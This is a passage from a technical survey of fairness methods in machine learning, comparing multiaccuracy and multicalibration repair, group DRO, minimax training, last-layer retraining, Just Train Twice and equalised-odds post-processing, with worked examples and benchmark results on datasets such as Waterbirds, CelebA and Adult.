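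Globus-Harris and Livni Navon worked out which condition follows from each kind of correction. Their algorithm repeatedly looks for a correction that lowers the squared error and stops when no available correction lowers it enough.

- If the corrections can depend only on a person's features, the final model is multiaccurate.
- If a correction can also apply to one range of current scores, the model is multicalibrated after a final rounding of its scores.
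- If a correction can also apply to one range of a test's values, the model satisfies a still stricter condition, *level-set multicalibration*. This requires calibration among people who share both a score and a value of the test.

The final rounding is unavoidable. Suppose half of a group's members have label 1, and a model gives each member a slightly different score within a millionth of 0.5. The calibration error is about 0.5, even though the scores are right for every practical purpose, because each person is the only one with that exact score and has a label of 0 or 1. Rounding all the scores to 0.5 reduces the error to zero.

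More flexible corrections also allow a looser stopping rule. If each correction can change only one range of scores, reaching a multicalibration error of ε requires continuing until no correction lowers the squared error by more than an amount proportional to ε⁴. If a correction can raise the scores in some ranges and lower them in others at once, an amount proportional to ε² is enough. But the richer set of corrections is harder to learn from a small sample. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon conclude that avoiding bins during training moves the difficulty they cause elsewhere and does not necessarily reduce the number of examples needed. Their guarantees cover squared error and calibration.

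### Audits with incomplete labels

Labelled examples are the scarcest resource for the repairer that Kim and colleagues had in mind. Futami and Ishida (2026), in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration*, showed that an audit can work with less than a full set of labels. A hospital might have a list of confirmed cases of a disease and a larger set of patients whose status is unknown. If π is the share of the population with label 1, the test value of c equals

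E[c(x) · f(x)] − π × (average of c(x) among people with label 1).

The first term needs no labels, and the second needs only confirmed cases and the value of π. The same formula covers multicalibration if c also depends on the score.

Suppose a group makes up 10% of patients and has an average score of 0.3, so the first term is 0.03. If 20% of all patients have the disease and a quarter of the confirmed cases belong to the group, the second term is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. The test value is −0.02, so the model scores the group 0.02/0.1 = 0.2 too low on average. If the hospital wrongly believed that π was 15%, it would calculate that the scores were only 0.075 too low. The formula also requires the confirmed cases to be a representative sample of all cases. If doctors overlook the disease more often in one group, that group will be under-represented among confirmed cases, and the audit will understate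 how badly the model serves it.

In experiments on four tabular data sets, estimates from confirmed cases and unlabelled people were mostly close to those from full labels. Estimates from positive cases with a stated confidence for each were less reliable, probably because the confidences came from another model. Futami and Ishida also used incomplete labels to correct the models. This reduced multicalibration error in many cases, especially for models that were trained on incomplete labels and started with larger errors. Overall accuracy did not fall much. On photographs and online comments, Platt scaling was again competitive, particularly for overall calibration.

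### Confidence scores for language models

Multicalibration can also apply to a language model's answers. The score is then the estimated probability that an answer is correct, and the label is 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The groups could be kinds of question, such as medical and historical, so that answers given 80% confidence would be correct about 80% of the time in each group.

Hansen and colleagues report that in 2024 Detommaso and colleagues used multicalibration to improve such confidence scores. The standard algorithm tended to overfit, so Detommaso's team stopped it early and adapted the bins to the data. The team aimed to improve the calibration of the model's confidence overall and, as far as Hansen and colleagues know, did not report results for protected groups. A better confidence score can help a user decide when to check an answer, but it does not change the answer.

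## Retraining and reweighting methods compared

A developer who can retrain a model has other ways to help a badly served group. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, which gives small groups little influence. Most of the alternatives give small groups more influence. These methods differ in whether the developer must know the groups and in how much accuracy the model loses for other people.

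Researchers have tested many of these methods on two sets of photographs, Waterbirds and CelebA. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built Waterbirds by combining photographs of birds with separate backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The 4,795 training pictures consist of 3,498 landbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water, but only 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures show blond men.

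In both datasets, a network can reach high average accuracy by relying on a *spurious correlation*, a pattern that usually holds in the training data but has nothing to do with the right answer, such as water behind a waterbird. Worst-group accuracy here means the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of label and background, or of label and gender.

### Group distributionally robust optimisation

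Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the highest average loss in any listed group instead of the average loss over everyone. Every training example needs a group label, but the trained model predicts without one. Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm keeps a weight for each group and raises it when the model does badly on that group.

```
q = equal weights for all groups
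repeat:
    draw a group g at random and a labelled example from it
    q[g] = q[g] * exp(step size * loss on the example)
    rescale q so that the weights add up to 1
    take a gradient step on q[g] * loss
```

If the loss is convex, so that any local minimum is also a global minimum, averaging the models produced during training gives a model whose worst-group loss approaches the best possible value. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of training steps. Neural networks do not meet the convexity condition.

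Group DRO can also fail with large networks, because they can memorise their training data. The loss is then close to zero in every group, so there is almost nothing left to improve. With standard settings, group DRO classified 41.1% of blond men in CelebA correctly, the same as ordinary training. Sagawa and colleagues solved this by preventing the network from fitting the training data perfectly, either with a much stronger penalty on large weights or by stopping training early. With the stronger penalty, group DRO classified 86.7% of blond men correctly, compared with 37.8% for ordinary training.

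Models still generalised worse on small groups. On Waterbirds, accuracy fell by 15.4 percentage points from training to test pictures for the smallest group and by 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to the loss of a group with n training examples, where C is a constant the developer tunes. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the landbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%.

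A simpler method gives each group a fixed weight, inversely proportional to its size. This came close to group DRO on both sets of photographs. But on MultiNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another, its worst-group accuracy was 64.8%, compared with 66.4% for ordinary training and 77.7% for group DRO. Fixed weights don't account for how hard each group is to learn. Sagawa and colleagues also gave an example with a non-convex loss and two data points where no choice of fixed weights finds the best worst-case model.

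### Minimax training and separate classifiers

In *Minimax Group Fairness*, Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020) pursue the same goal with a procedure that can use any ordinary training program. They describe it as a game between a learner and a regulator. In each round, the learner trains a new model to minimise the weighted sum of the group errors. The regulator then multiplies each group's weight by exp(η × the group's error), where η is a step size. The weights start at the groups' shares of the population, so the first round is ordinary training.

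The group in the earlier example makes up 5% of the population and has an error of 40%, against 2% for everyone else. If the errors stayed the same and η were 1, this group would have about 70% of the total weight after ten rounds. In practice its error falls as its weight grows, and the weights settle when no further shift would raise the weighted error.

The final model picks one of the trained models at random for each prediction. With K groups, ln K/(2ε²) rounds bring its worst-group training error within ε of the lowest possible value. For four groups and ε = 0.05, that is 278 rounds. The proof assumes that the learner finds the model with the lowest weighted error in every round. This is realistic for least-squares regression but not for yes-or-no classification error, where Diana and colleagues had to use approximate methods. How well the result carries over to new people depends mainly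 on the number of examples in the smallest group.

A second version limits how much the error rises for everyone else. The developer sets a maximum group error, and the algorithm minimises the overall error subject to that limit. This is often more useful, because a slightly higher limit can allow a much lower overall error. But the guarantee is far weaker. For the same four groups and ε = 0.05, the theorem requires 16.6 million rounds.

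If groups do not overlap, the developer can train a separate classifier for each. Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues (2017), in *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning*, call this decoupling. They define the "cost of coupling" as the most accuracy that a family of classifiers can lose, on any population, when all groups must share one classifier. For example, suppose a high value of some feature means label 1 in one group and label 0 in another, and a low value means the reverse. Separate classifiers can label everyone correctly. A single linear classifier that receives the feature and the group can correctly label only three of the four combinations of feature value and group, so it loses 25 percentage points if they are equally common. A decision tree of unlimited size loses nothing, because it can split on group first.

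Separate classifiers need the group label at prediction time, and using it may be illegal in lending or insurance. Each classifier also learns only from its own group's data, which was a problem for the separate networks in Kim and colleagues' experiments. Minimax training avoids both drawbacks and allows overlapping groups.

### Retraining only the last layer

A network's last layer combines the features computed by the earlier layers into a score. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) showed that a network can compute good features and still use them badly. They trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which every bird appeared on its usual background. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on normal test pictures but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, so the network had learned to recognise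 the birds.

Their repair keeps the features and replaces the last layer:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way, without group labels.
2. Take held-out examples with group labels. Keep everyone in the smallest group and a random sample of the same size from each other group.
3. Fit a new last layer to these examples by logistic regression, with a penalty that sets many of the weights to zero.
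4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with ten random samples and average the weights.

The examples must be held out because the method works much worse on data the network was trained on. The strength of the penalty is the only setting to tune.

Multiaccuracy Boost is almost the same as last-layer retraining when its auditor is a linear function h of the network's last-layer features. The log-odds of the initial score are also a weighted sum of those features, so subtracting a multiple of h only changes the last layer's weights. The remaining differences are the split at 1/2, any limit on the size of h, and the balanced sample.

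### When nobody has labelled the groups

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, wanted to protect every group above a certain size without knowing who belonged to it. They were concerned about services that retrain on data from their users. People who get poor results leave, so the next model has fewer examples of them and serves them even worse. In a simulation with two groups that started with 1,000 users each and equal accuracy, one group had almost disappeared after 500 rounds.

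The method of Hashimoto and colleagues minimises the highest weighted average loss over all allowed reweightings of the population. The weights must average 1, and their average squared distance from 1 can be at most r. Putting all the weight on a group of mass γ gives its members a weight of 1/γ and everyone else 0, which requires r to be at least 1/γ − 1. If r is that large, the method minimises an upper bound on the loss of every group of mass γ or more. Hashimoto and colleagues set r to (1/γ − 1)², which is much larger than 1/γ − 1 when γ is small.

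The bound can be very loose. The same 5% group has a true error of 40%, but the bound is 88% with r = 19, the smallest sufficient value, and 100% with Hashimoto and colleagues' value of 361. It is loose because it must also hold for a group made up mostly of people the model gets wrong. The bound is tighter when losses differ a lot between groups and little within them.

Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, tried to avoid this problem by protecting only groups that a simple function can identify, much as multiaccuracy does. They alternately trained a learner to minimise the weighted loss and an adversary to choose weights that maximise it. The adversary computes each person's weight from their features and true label, so it cannot pick out arbitrary individuals. A linear adversary worked best in their experiments.

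The adversary resembles Kim and colleagues' auditor, but it outputs training weights instead of a correction to the scores. It also uses the true label, which an auditor's function cannot do because nobody knows a new person's label yet.

Lahoti and colleagues measured AUC, the probability that the model gives a random person with label 1 a higher score than a random person with label 0. They used no group labels, even for tuning. The lowest AUC of any group rose from 0.867 to 0.881 on Adult, the income data from the original multiaccuracy experiments, and from 0.790 to 0.798 on law school data. It fell from 0.674 to 0.658 on COMPAS, a data set about reoffending. Lahoti and colleagues attribute the drop to noisy labels and the difficulty of identifying race in COMPAS. A linear model predicted race with 61% accuracy on COMPAS, compared with 90% on Adult. But about 90% of the people in Kim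 and colleagues' version of Adult are white, so always guessing "white" would be about as accurate.

*Just Train Twice*, or JTT (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021), is simpler. It trains a first model for a limited number of steps and collects the training examples that the model misclassifies. It then trains a second model on the full data, with each of those examples repeated w times. If the first model relies on a spurious correlation, its mistakes should come mostly from the groups where the correlation fails.

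On Waterbirds, the set of misclassified pictures included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but these made up only 19.1% of the set. More than half were waterbirds on water, which the first model probably missed because waterbirds are rare in the training data. Removing them from the set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Replacing every picture in the set with another from the same group made almost no difference, so the benefit came from the mix of groups and not from particular hard examples.

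### Upweighting mistakes compared with fitting residuals

JTT and Multiaccuracy Boost both start from a model's mistakes, but they respond differently to apparent mistakes caused by wrong labels. A small artificial example shows why.

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 photographs, half of waterbirds (label 1) and half of landbirds (label 0). The background matches the bird in 95% of them, and the bird's visible shape matches its type in 90%, independently of the background. A model may use only one of these clues, and it can predict either the label the clue suggests or the opposite one. Ordinary training picks the background, which gives the wrong label for 500 photographs. These are all the landbirds on water and waterbirds on land, so the error in both groups is 100%.

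JTT counts each misclassified photograph w times and trains a second model, which uses the rule with the smallest weighted number of mistakes. In the last column, a random 10% of the labels are reversed.

| Rule | True error | Weighted mistakes, correct labels | Weighted mistakes, 10% of labels reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the background | 5% | 500w | 1,400w |
| Follow the shape | 10% in every group | 950 + 50w | 900 + 900w |
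| Do the opposite of the background | 95% | 9,500 | 8,600 |

With correct labels, JTT selects the shape rule for any w between 2.2 and 170. The error in the two small groups falls from 100% to 10%, while the overall error rises from 5% to 10%. With noisy labels, only 450 of the 1,400 apparent mistakes come from the small groups, and the other 950 are due to wrong labels. The useful range of w shrinks to between 1.8 and 8.6. At w = 20, JTT would select the reversed background rule, which misclassifies about 95% of all photographs.

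Now suppose an auditor fits the residuals of the background model with a tree that splits on both the background and the bird's shape. Of the 700 photographs with water in the background and a landbird's shape, 68% show waterbirds, but the noisy labels mark only 64% as waterbirds. Random noise in fewer than half of the labels moves every average towards 1/2 but never past it. The corrections therefore lower the model's score for these photographs towards 0.64 instead of 0.68, and no decision changes.

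However, the corrections fix none of the 500 original mistakes. The background is the better clue in this population, so a score of 0.68 is correct on average, but the landbirds among the 700 are still misclassified. The auditor cannot single them out because the features don't separate them from the waterbirds. JTT classifies more of them correctly only by making more mistakes elsewhere.

The repairer can get the same improvement by auditing on a population in which all four combinations of bird and background are equally common. In that population, only 10% of the photographs with water and a landbird's shape show waterbirds, although label noise raises the share labeled as waterbirds to 18%. With a small enough tolerance, the repaired model classifies birds by shape and has a 10% error rate in every group. Last-layer retraining uses balanced data for the same reason.

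The noise in this example is random, which favours the auditor. If annotators had consistently mislabelled one group, that group's average residual would be wrong and both methods would learn the error.

Lahoti and colleagues ran a related experiment on Adult, reversing a growing share of the training labels. Their method and Hashimoto and colleagues' both became less accurate for women, and the two performed about equally until more than 20% of the labels were wrong. Beyond that point, the accuracy of Hashimoto and colleagues' method dropped sharply. Lahoti and colleagues had set it to protect a group of 20%, and it probably failed because the mislabeled examples alone could fill a group of that size.

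### Results on Waterbirds and CelebA

The table combines results from 2019 to 2022 by Liu and colleagues, Sagawa and colleagues, and Kirichenko and colleagues. Current models may behave differently. The version of robust optimisation in the second row minimises the average loss over the fraction of examples with the highest loss, and is closely related to Hashimoto and colleagues' method.

| Accuracy (%) | Waterbirds: worst group | Waterbirds: average | CelebA: worst group | CelebA: average |
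|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.6 | 97.3 | 47.2 | 95.6 |
| Robust optimisation over unknown groups | 75.9 | 96.0 | 64.4 | 82.5 |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7 | 93.3 | 81.1 | 88.0 |
| Fixed weights by group size | 88.0 | 95.1 | 83.3 | 92.9 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 93.5 | 88.9 | 92.9 |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.9 | 94.2 | 88.3 | 91.3 |

Methods that use group labels did best, and the difference between group DRO and last-layer retraining is too small to matter. Sagawa and colleagues report a standard error of 2.3 percentage points for group DRO on blond men, which implies that the test set contained fewer than 200 of them.

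A very simple method, ordinary training on a random subset with equally many examples from each group, came close to both. Kirichenko and colleagues cite earlier results in which its worst-group accuracy was 89.1% on Waterbirds and 85.6% on CelebA. For Waterbirds, such a subset has only 4 × 56 = 224 pictures, although the network had already learned general features from ImageNet, a much larger collection.

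Both methods improved accuracy for the worst group but made many more mistakes on everyone else. Among 10,000 people with CelebA's mix of groups, about 85 are blond men. By the figures in the table, JTT makes 29 fewer mistakes on them but about 760 more in total. Compared with Sagawa and colleagues' own baseline, group DRO makes 35 fewer mistakes on blond men but about 200 more in total. Either method may still be worthwhile if misclassifying about half of a group is unacceptable.

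*Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) shows the same trade-off within a single method. The method's main setting controls how strongly training favours minority groups. On Waterbirds, CelebA and a third image dataset, average accuracy fell steadily as the setting increased, while worst-group accuracy peaked at about the value theory predicted.

### How much depends on tuning

Part of the apparent gain from these methods reflects weak baselines. On Waterbirds, ordinary training had a worst-group accuracy of 60.0% with Sagawa and colleagues' standard settings, 72.6% in Liu and colleagues' experiments and 74.9% in Kirichenko and colleagues'. Group DRO's 91.4% is about 31 points above the lowest baseline but only 16.5 points above the highest. On CelebA the baseline varied much less, from 41.1% to about 47%, so most of the improvement remains even when measured against the highest baseline.

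The methods that train without group labels usually still need them for tuning. In the artificial example, a developer who chose w by average accuracy would pick w = 1, which is ordinary training. Liu and colleagues found the same problem in practice.

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Waterbirds, tuned for the average | Waterbirds, tuned for the worst group | CelebA, tuned for the average | CelebA, tuned for the worst group |
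|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust optimisation over unknown groups | 62.0 | 75.9 | 36.1 | 64.4 |
| Just Train Twice | 62.5 | 86.7 | 40.6 | 81.1 |

When tuned without group labels, both methods did worse than ordinary training had in Liu and colleagues' main comparison, where ordinary training was tuned for the worst group. But JTT kept its accuracy on Waterbirds when only 119 validation pictures had group labels. With half as many, its accuracy dropped to 76.0%.

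Research from 2025 and 2026 still depends on group labels. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) reports that all the methods it compares use group information to select the final model, even those designed to train without it. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) gives evidence that labels matter more for validation than for training. Its method guesses the group labels of the training examples and tunes itself to lower the worst group's validation loss. Even when many of the guesses were wrong, worst-group validation accuracy fell much less than the accuracy of the guesses.

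Tuning for the worst group becomes unreliable when there are many groups, because the lowest of many noisy accuracies is partly due to chance. In *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025), tuning for the average accuracy of the three worst groups gave better worst-group accuracy on test data than tuning for the single worst group. In one setting with many groups, even tuning for overall accuracy worked slightly better.

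The developer must also choose the right groups. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) tested group DRO and resampling on digits, chest X-rays, celebrity photographs and online comments, dividing the same data into groups in different ways. Some divisions improved worst-group accuracy, while others lowered it below the level of ordinary training. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) concludes that methods using group labels can be preferable when the developer knows all the groups that will matter in use. In its tests on hospital records, ordinary training tuned for the worst group reached 72.1% on that group and 80.0% on average, a far smaller gap than on CelebA.

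Even when groups are labelled correctly, their makeup can change after training. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), most existing methods lost worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds when the minority group contained a different mix of bird species at test time. The paper also repeats part of the test with corrected labels because some birds in the original data are mislabelled. Small differences between methods on Waterbirds are therefore not very reliable.

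### Comparison with multiaccuracy boosting

Kim and colleagues tested boosting against retraining part of the network and against separate models for each group. This section compares boosting with group DRO, minimax training, robust optimisation over unknown groups, adversarial reweighting and JTT based on how the methods work, not on shared experiments. Liu and colleagues, for instance, discussed Kim and colleagues' method as related work but did not test it.

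Halevy, Hou and Badrinath (2025) ran the closest recent experiment in *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them ALL*, testing 13 methods on census data from ten US states over four years, with up to 81 groups defined by race and disability. They used a simpler form of multiaccuracy repair that adds a fixed number to the scores of each listed group, so it needs group labels. They compared it with training on batches balanced by group, and with Mixup, which trains on blends of two people's records.

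The score in the table averages the percentage gain in balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for label 0 and label 1) and the percentage reduction in the worst group's multicalibration error, both measured relative to ordinary training.

| Change in combined score (%) | Employment, all groups | Income, all groups | Employment, disabled people only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batches balanced by group | −2.7 | −3.0 | +2.1 |
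| Multiaccuracy repair | −0.5 | 0.0 | +0.4 |
| Multicalibration repair | +8.3 | +9.9 | −15.3 |
| Mixup | +2.9 | +1.2 | −23.2 |

Balancing helped when there was one large group and hurt when there were many. Halevy and colleagues suggest that balanced batches leave the model with too few examples of everyone else. Multiaccuracy repair made almost no difference, which is unsurprising because it applied only a constant shift to each group, a much weaker correction than a tree or a linear function. The score also favours multicalibration by design. Balanced accuracy fell slightly on average for every method, so all the gains came from better calibration and are little evidence of fewer wrong decisions.

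In the next table, α is the tolerance and γ is the group mass, as before. The costs come from the experiments above, and changes in average accuracy are relative to ordinary training in the same paper.

| Method | Access to weights | Group labels in training | Group labels for tuning | Data | Guarantee | Known cost to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiaccuracy Boost | None | No | No | 855 to 6,263 audit examples in the experiments | Error in audited groups at most 3 × initial error + 4α/γ | Men's error on LFW+a rose from 0.7% to 3.2% |
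| Group DRO | Full retraining | Yes | Yes | Full training set | Approaches the best worst-group loss if the loss is convex | Average fell 3.5 points on Waterbirds, 2.0 on CelebA |
| Minimax training | Repeated retraining | Yes | Only to choose an error limit | Full training set | Worst-group training error within ε of the best, given a perfect learner | Higher overall error, which a limit can reduce |
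| Separate classifiers | New models | Yes, and for predictions | No | Enough examples in every group | Best possible training error in each group, given a perfect learner | Small groups lose the benefit of other people's data |
| Last-layer retraining | Inner features and last layer | Only for the last layer | Yes | Small balanced set | None | Average fell 3.9 points on Waterbirds, 4.0 on CelebA |
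| Robust optimisation over unknown groups | Full retraining | No | Usually | Full training set | Upper bound on the loss of any group above a chosen size | Average fell 13.1 points on CelebA |
| Adversarial reweighting | Full retraining | No | No | Full training set | None | Lowest group AUC fell by 0.016 on COMPAS |
| Just Train Twice | Two full trainings | No | Yes | Full training set and a small validation set | None | Average fell 4.0 points on Waterbirds, 7.6 on CelebA |

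Multiaccuracy Boost is the only one of these methods that a customer with just query access to a model can use without building a new one. A model owner with a few hundred group-labelled examples should probably try last-layer retraining first, because it takes little compute, has one setting to tune and matched group DRO on both sets of photographs.

An owner without a list of groups could combine the approaches. Kim and colleagues suggest using an auditor to find the groups that need help and training separate classifiers for them. The same groups could also be used in group DRO, and the 2026 results on guessed labels suggest that the groups need not be exact. But a poor choice of groups can lower worst-group accuracy, so the owner would still need some validation examples with trustworthy group labels to check whether retraining had helped.

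## Methods that equalise error rates between groups

Multiaccuracy Boost and most of the retraining methods aim to lower errors in the groups where they are most common, and any narrowing of the gap between groups is a side effect. Other methods aim to close the gap itself. A model counts as fair under these methods if some rate, such as the share of good applicants it turns down, is the same in every group. A model can meet that standard while serving every group badly, and a multiaccurate model can still have large gaps between groups.

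### Demographic parity and equalised odds

Suppose a decision of 1 means that a bank grants a loan, and label 1 means that the applicant would repay it.

- *Demographic parity* requires the same share of positive decisions in every group.
- *Equalised odds* requires the same *true positive rate* and the same *false positive rate* in every group. These are the shares of people with label 1 and with label 0, respectively, who get a decision of 1.
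- *Equal opportunity* requires only the same true positive rate, so that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whatever their group.

In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed the second and third conditions because they saw two flaws in demographic parity. A bank could satisfy it by accepting the best applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from another, which may happen unintentionally if the bank has little data on the second group. Demographic parity also rules out perfect predictions whenever the groups would repay at different rates, whereas equalised odds always permits them.

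However, a model that is as good as the data allows can fail equalised odds completely. Suppose that 80% of group A and 20% of group B have label 1, and that no feature reveals anything more. A model that scores everyone in A at 0.8 and everyone in B at 0.2 is multicalibrated and has a 20% error rate in both groups. But it accepts all of A and none of B, so its true and false positive rates are both 100% in A and both 0% in B. Equalised odds would require the same chance of acceptance for everyone. If the groups were equally large, half of all decisions would then be wrong.

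### Adjusting decisions by group

Hardt and colleagues achieve equalised odds by post-processing, but unlike Multiaccuracy Boost, their method needs each person's group at prediction time. If the model returns only labels, the method sets the probability that the final decision is 1 for each of the four combinations of group and initial decision. The error rates and the expected loss are linear in these probabilities, so a linear program can find the values that equalise the error rates with the lowest expected loss.

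If the model returns scores, the method can use a separate cut-off for each group. Raising a cut-off lowers both the true positive rate and the false positive rate, and the pairs of rates that a group can reach form a curve. The curves of two groups may not meet at any useful point, in which case the method uses two cut-offs within a group. It accepts people above the higher one, refuses people below the lower one, and decides at random for those in between. This also makes the pairs under the curve available. A common pair must lie on or under every group's curve, so the group with the least informative scores limits the result for everyone. Equal opportunity needs only one cut-off per group and no randomness.

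Equalising error rates can make one group worse off without helping the other, as in the following example. Each group has 1,000 members, half with label 1, and the model returns only labels.

| | True positive rate | False positive rate | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A before | 90% | 10% | 100 |
| Group B before | 70% | 30% | 300 |
| Group A after | 70% | 30% | 300 |
| Group B after | 70% | 30% | 300 |

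If both kinds of mistake are weighted equally, no adjustment of B's decisions improves on its current rates, so the linear program has to worsen A's rates to match B's. It reverses a randomly chosen quarter of the decisions in A. A's true positive rate becomes 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and its false positive rate becomes 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.3.

The method does help a badly served group if the scores rank its members well but are on the wrong scale. If a model ranked members of group B as accurately as members of group A but scored everyone in B 0.2 too low, a lower cut-off for B would equalise the rates without changing any decision in A.

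### Fairness gerrymandering

Equal rates in a short list of groups can hide unequal rates in their combinations. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) give the example of a classifier that accepts only Black men and white women, in a population where all four combinations are equally common. It accepts half of each race and half of each gender, but no Black women or white men.

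| Share accepted | Men | Women | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| All | 50% | 50% | 50% |

This classifier satisfies demographic parity for race and for gender but refuses every Black woman. If half of each combination has label 1, it also satisfies equalised odds for race and for gender. Kearns and colleagues call this *fairness gerrymandering*, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. As in the earlier example with age and sex, multiaccuracy would not detect the problem if the class contained only race and gender. A test for Black men would detect it, with a value of 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125.

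Kearns and colleagues therefore require approximate equality across a large class of groups. For false positives, they define a group's unfairness as

(share of the population that is in the group and has label 0) × |group's false positive rate − overall false positive rate|,

and require it to be at most a chosen tolerance. As in multiaccuracy, weighting by size weakens the guarantee for small groups. With a tolerance of 0.005, a group whose members with label 0 make up 2.5% of the population can have a false positive rate 20 percentage points above the overall one.

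The class must also exclude arbitrary groups, for the same reason as in multiaccuracy. *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) defends a similar restriction to protected or socially salient groups, because otherwise some artificially defined group would always have unequal error rates.

 

Kearns and colleagues remove violations during training, through a game between a learner and an auditor. In each round, both respond to the other's past choices:

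1. The auditor examines the average of all the classifiers so far and finds the group with the largest unfairness. If this exceeds the tolerance, the auditor adds a penalty for that group.
2. The learner trains a new classifier to minimise its error plus the average of the penalties so far.

The final model picks one of these classifiers at random for each prediction. The auditor in this method predicts the classifier's decisions from protected attributes, among people with label 0, whereas the auditor in Multiaccuracy Boost predicts the residual from any features. The two auditors' searches are equally hard in the worst case. The methods differ more in how they respond to what the auditor finds. The learner has to choose from a fixed class of classifiers, while boosting adds each correction to the model. Kim and colleagues argue that choosing from a fixed class limits accuracy.

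Kearns and colleagues tested the game on records of 1,994 US communities, predicting which had the most violent crime. The groups were all those a linear rule could define from 18 attributes, mostly about race. The error was about 12% with an unfairness of 0.025 and about 21% with no unfairness, so full equality added about 180 mistakes. Always predicting low crime is wrong 30% of the time. These figures come from the training data, so error and unfairness may be higher in new communities.

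Their proof covers a slower version of the game. With an accuracy of 0.05 and a failure probability of 5%, the proof's formula gives about 100 million rounds for this data set. The simpler version used in the experiment mostly settled within 8,000 rounds.

### Parity without group labels at prediction time

A face classifier doesn't know a person's skin type, and a lender may not be allowed to use an applicant's race. Xian and Zhao (2024), in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, replace the missing label with a second model that estimates the probability of belonging to each group. For demographic parity with equally costly mistakes, their rule amounts to accepting a person if

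probability of label 1 > 1/2 + 1/2 × (sum over groups of membership probability × group weight).

A linear program chooses the weights. Suppose they are 0.2 for group A and −0.2 for group B. The cut-off is then 0.6 for someone who certainly belongs to A, 0.4 for someone who certainly belongs to B, and 0.58 for someone with a 90% chance of belonging to A.

Equalised odds is harder, because the membership model must estimate the true label along with the group. Xian and Zhao proved that this model's multicalibration error bounds the remaining unfairness, so multicalibration, a stronger condition than multiaccuracy, can help achieve parity too. Their method did better than existing ones when they required very small gaps between groups. But training the membership model requires group labels, which Multiaccuracy Boost doesn't need.

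Post-processing is not always worse than training with a parity constraint. Xian and Zhao cite constructed cases where it does worse, but also experiments by Cruz and Hardt in which it gave better trade-offs on real data. According to *BiMi Sheets* (2025), Cruz and Hardt's software sets a separate cut-off for each group to make error rates exactly equal.

### What boosting did to the gaps

The error rates Kim and colleagues published show how the gaps between groups changed, although they did not try to close those gaps. All figures in the table are in percentage points.

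| Groups compared | Initial gap | Gap after boosting | Gap after retraining two layers | Boosting's change in the higher error | Boosting's change in the lower error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPB: darker women and lighter men | 39.8 | 11.7 | 6.8 | −27.3 | +0.8 |
| LFW+a: women and men | 22.4 | 8.1 | 9.3 | −11.8 | +2.5 |
| Adult: men and women | 14.9 | 11.1 | Not tested | −5.9 | −2.1 |
| Disease: old women and old men | 25.9 | 17.5 | Not tested | −10.3 | −1.9 |

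Every gap in error rates shrank, mainly because error fell for the worse-served group. On LFW+a, about a sixth of the narrowing came from more mistakes on men. On Adult, error fell for both sexes, but men's error remained about two and a half times women's.

The LFW+a row also shows why the gap is a poor way to rank repairs. Boosting left a smaller gap than retraining, but the retrained model made about 70 fewer mistakes on men and one or two fewer on women.

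Equalised odds compares error rates among people with the same true label, so these gaps in overall error are not in themselves violations of it. If label 1 means male, the false positive rate on PPB is the share of women whom the classifier labels as men. The difference in this rate between darker-skinned and lighter-skinned people fell from 34.6 percentage points to 11.5 after boosting and 5.8 after retraining. On LFW+a, the initial classifier was already close to equalised odds between races, but it served both groups of women badly, misclassifying 20.4% of Black women and 23.4% of other women.

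Applying Hardt and colleagues' linear program to the initial PPB decisions would have made them less accurate for lighter-skinned people, the better-served group. Given only labels, the program would match the error rates for darker-skinned people by changing "woman" to "man" for about 37% of the lighter-skinned people classified as women. Mistakes on lighter-skinned women would rise from 5 to about 38, and total mistakes from 41 to about 75. Boosting reduced the total to 16. A client with scores could do better than the label-only program by using a different cut-off for darker-skinned faces.

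### Whether equality matters in itself

Multiaccuracy requires a model's predictions to be correct on average in each group, but it doesn't limit the gaps between groups. Parity conditions limit those gaps without setting a minimum accuracy, so a model that refuses everyone satisfies all of them. The choice between the two approaches depends partly on what a badly served person is entitled to complain about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* covers both comparative and non-comparative complaints. If a service mistakes a woman for a man, she has a non-comparative complaint, which a lower error rate addresses. She may also have a comparative complaint if the service is almost always right about men.

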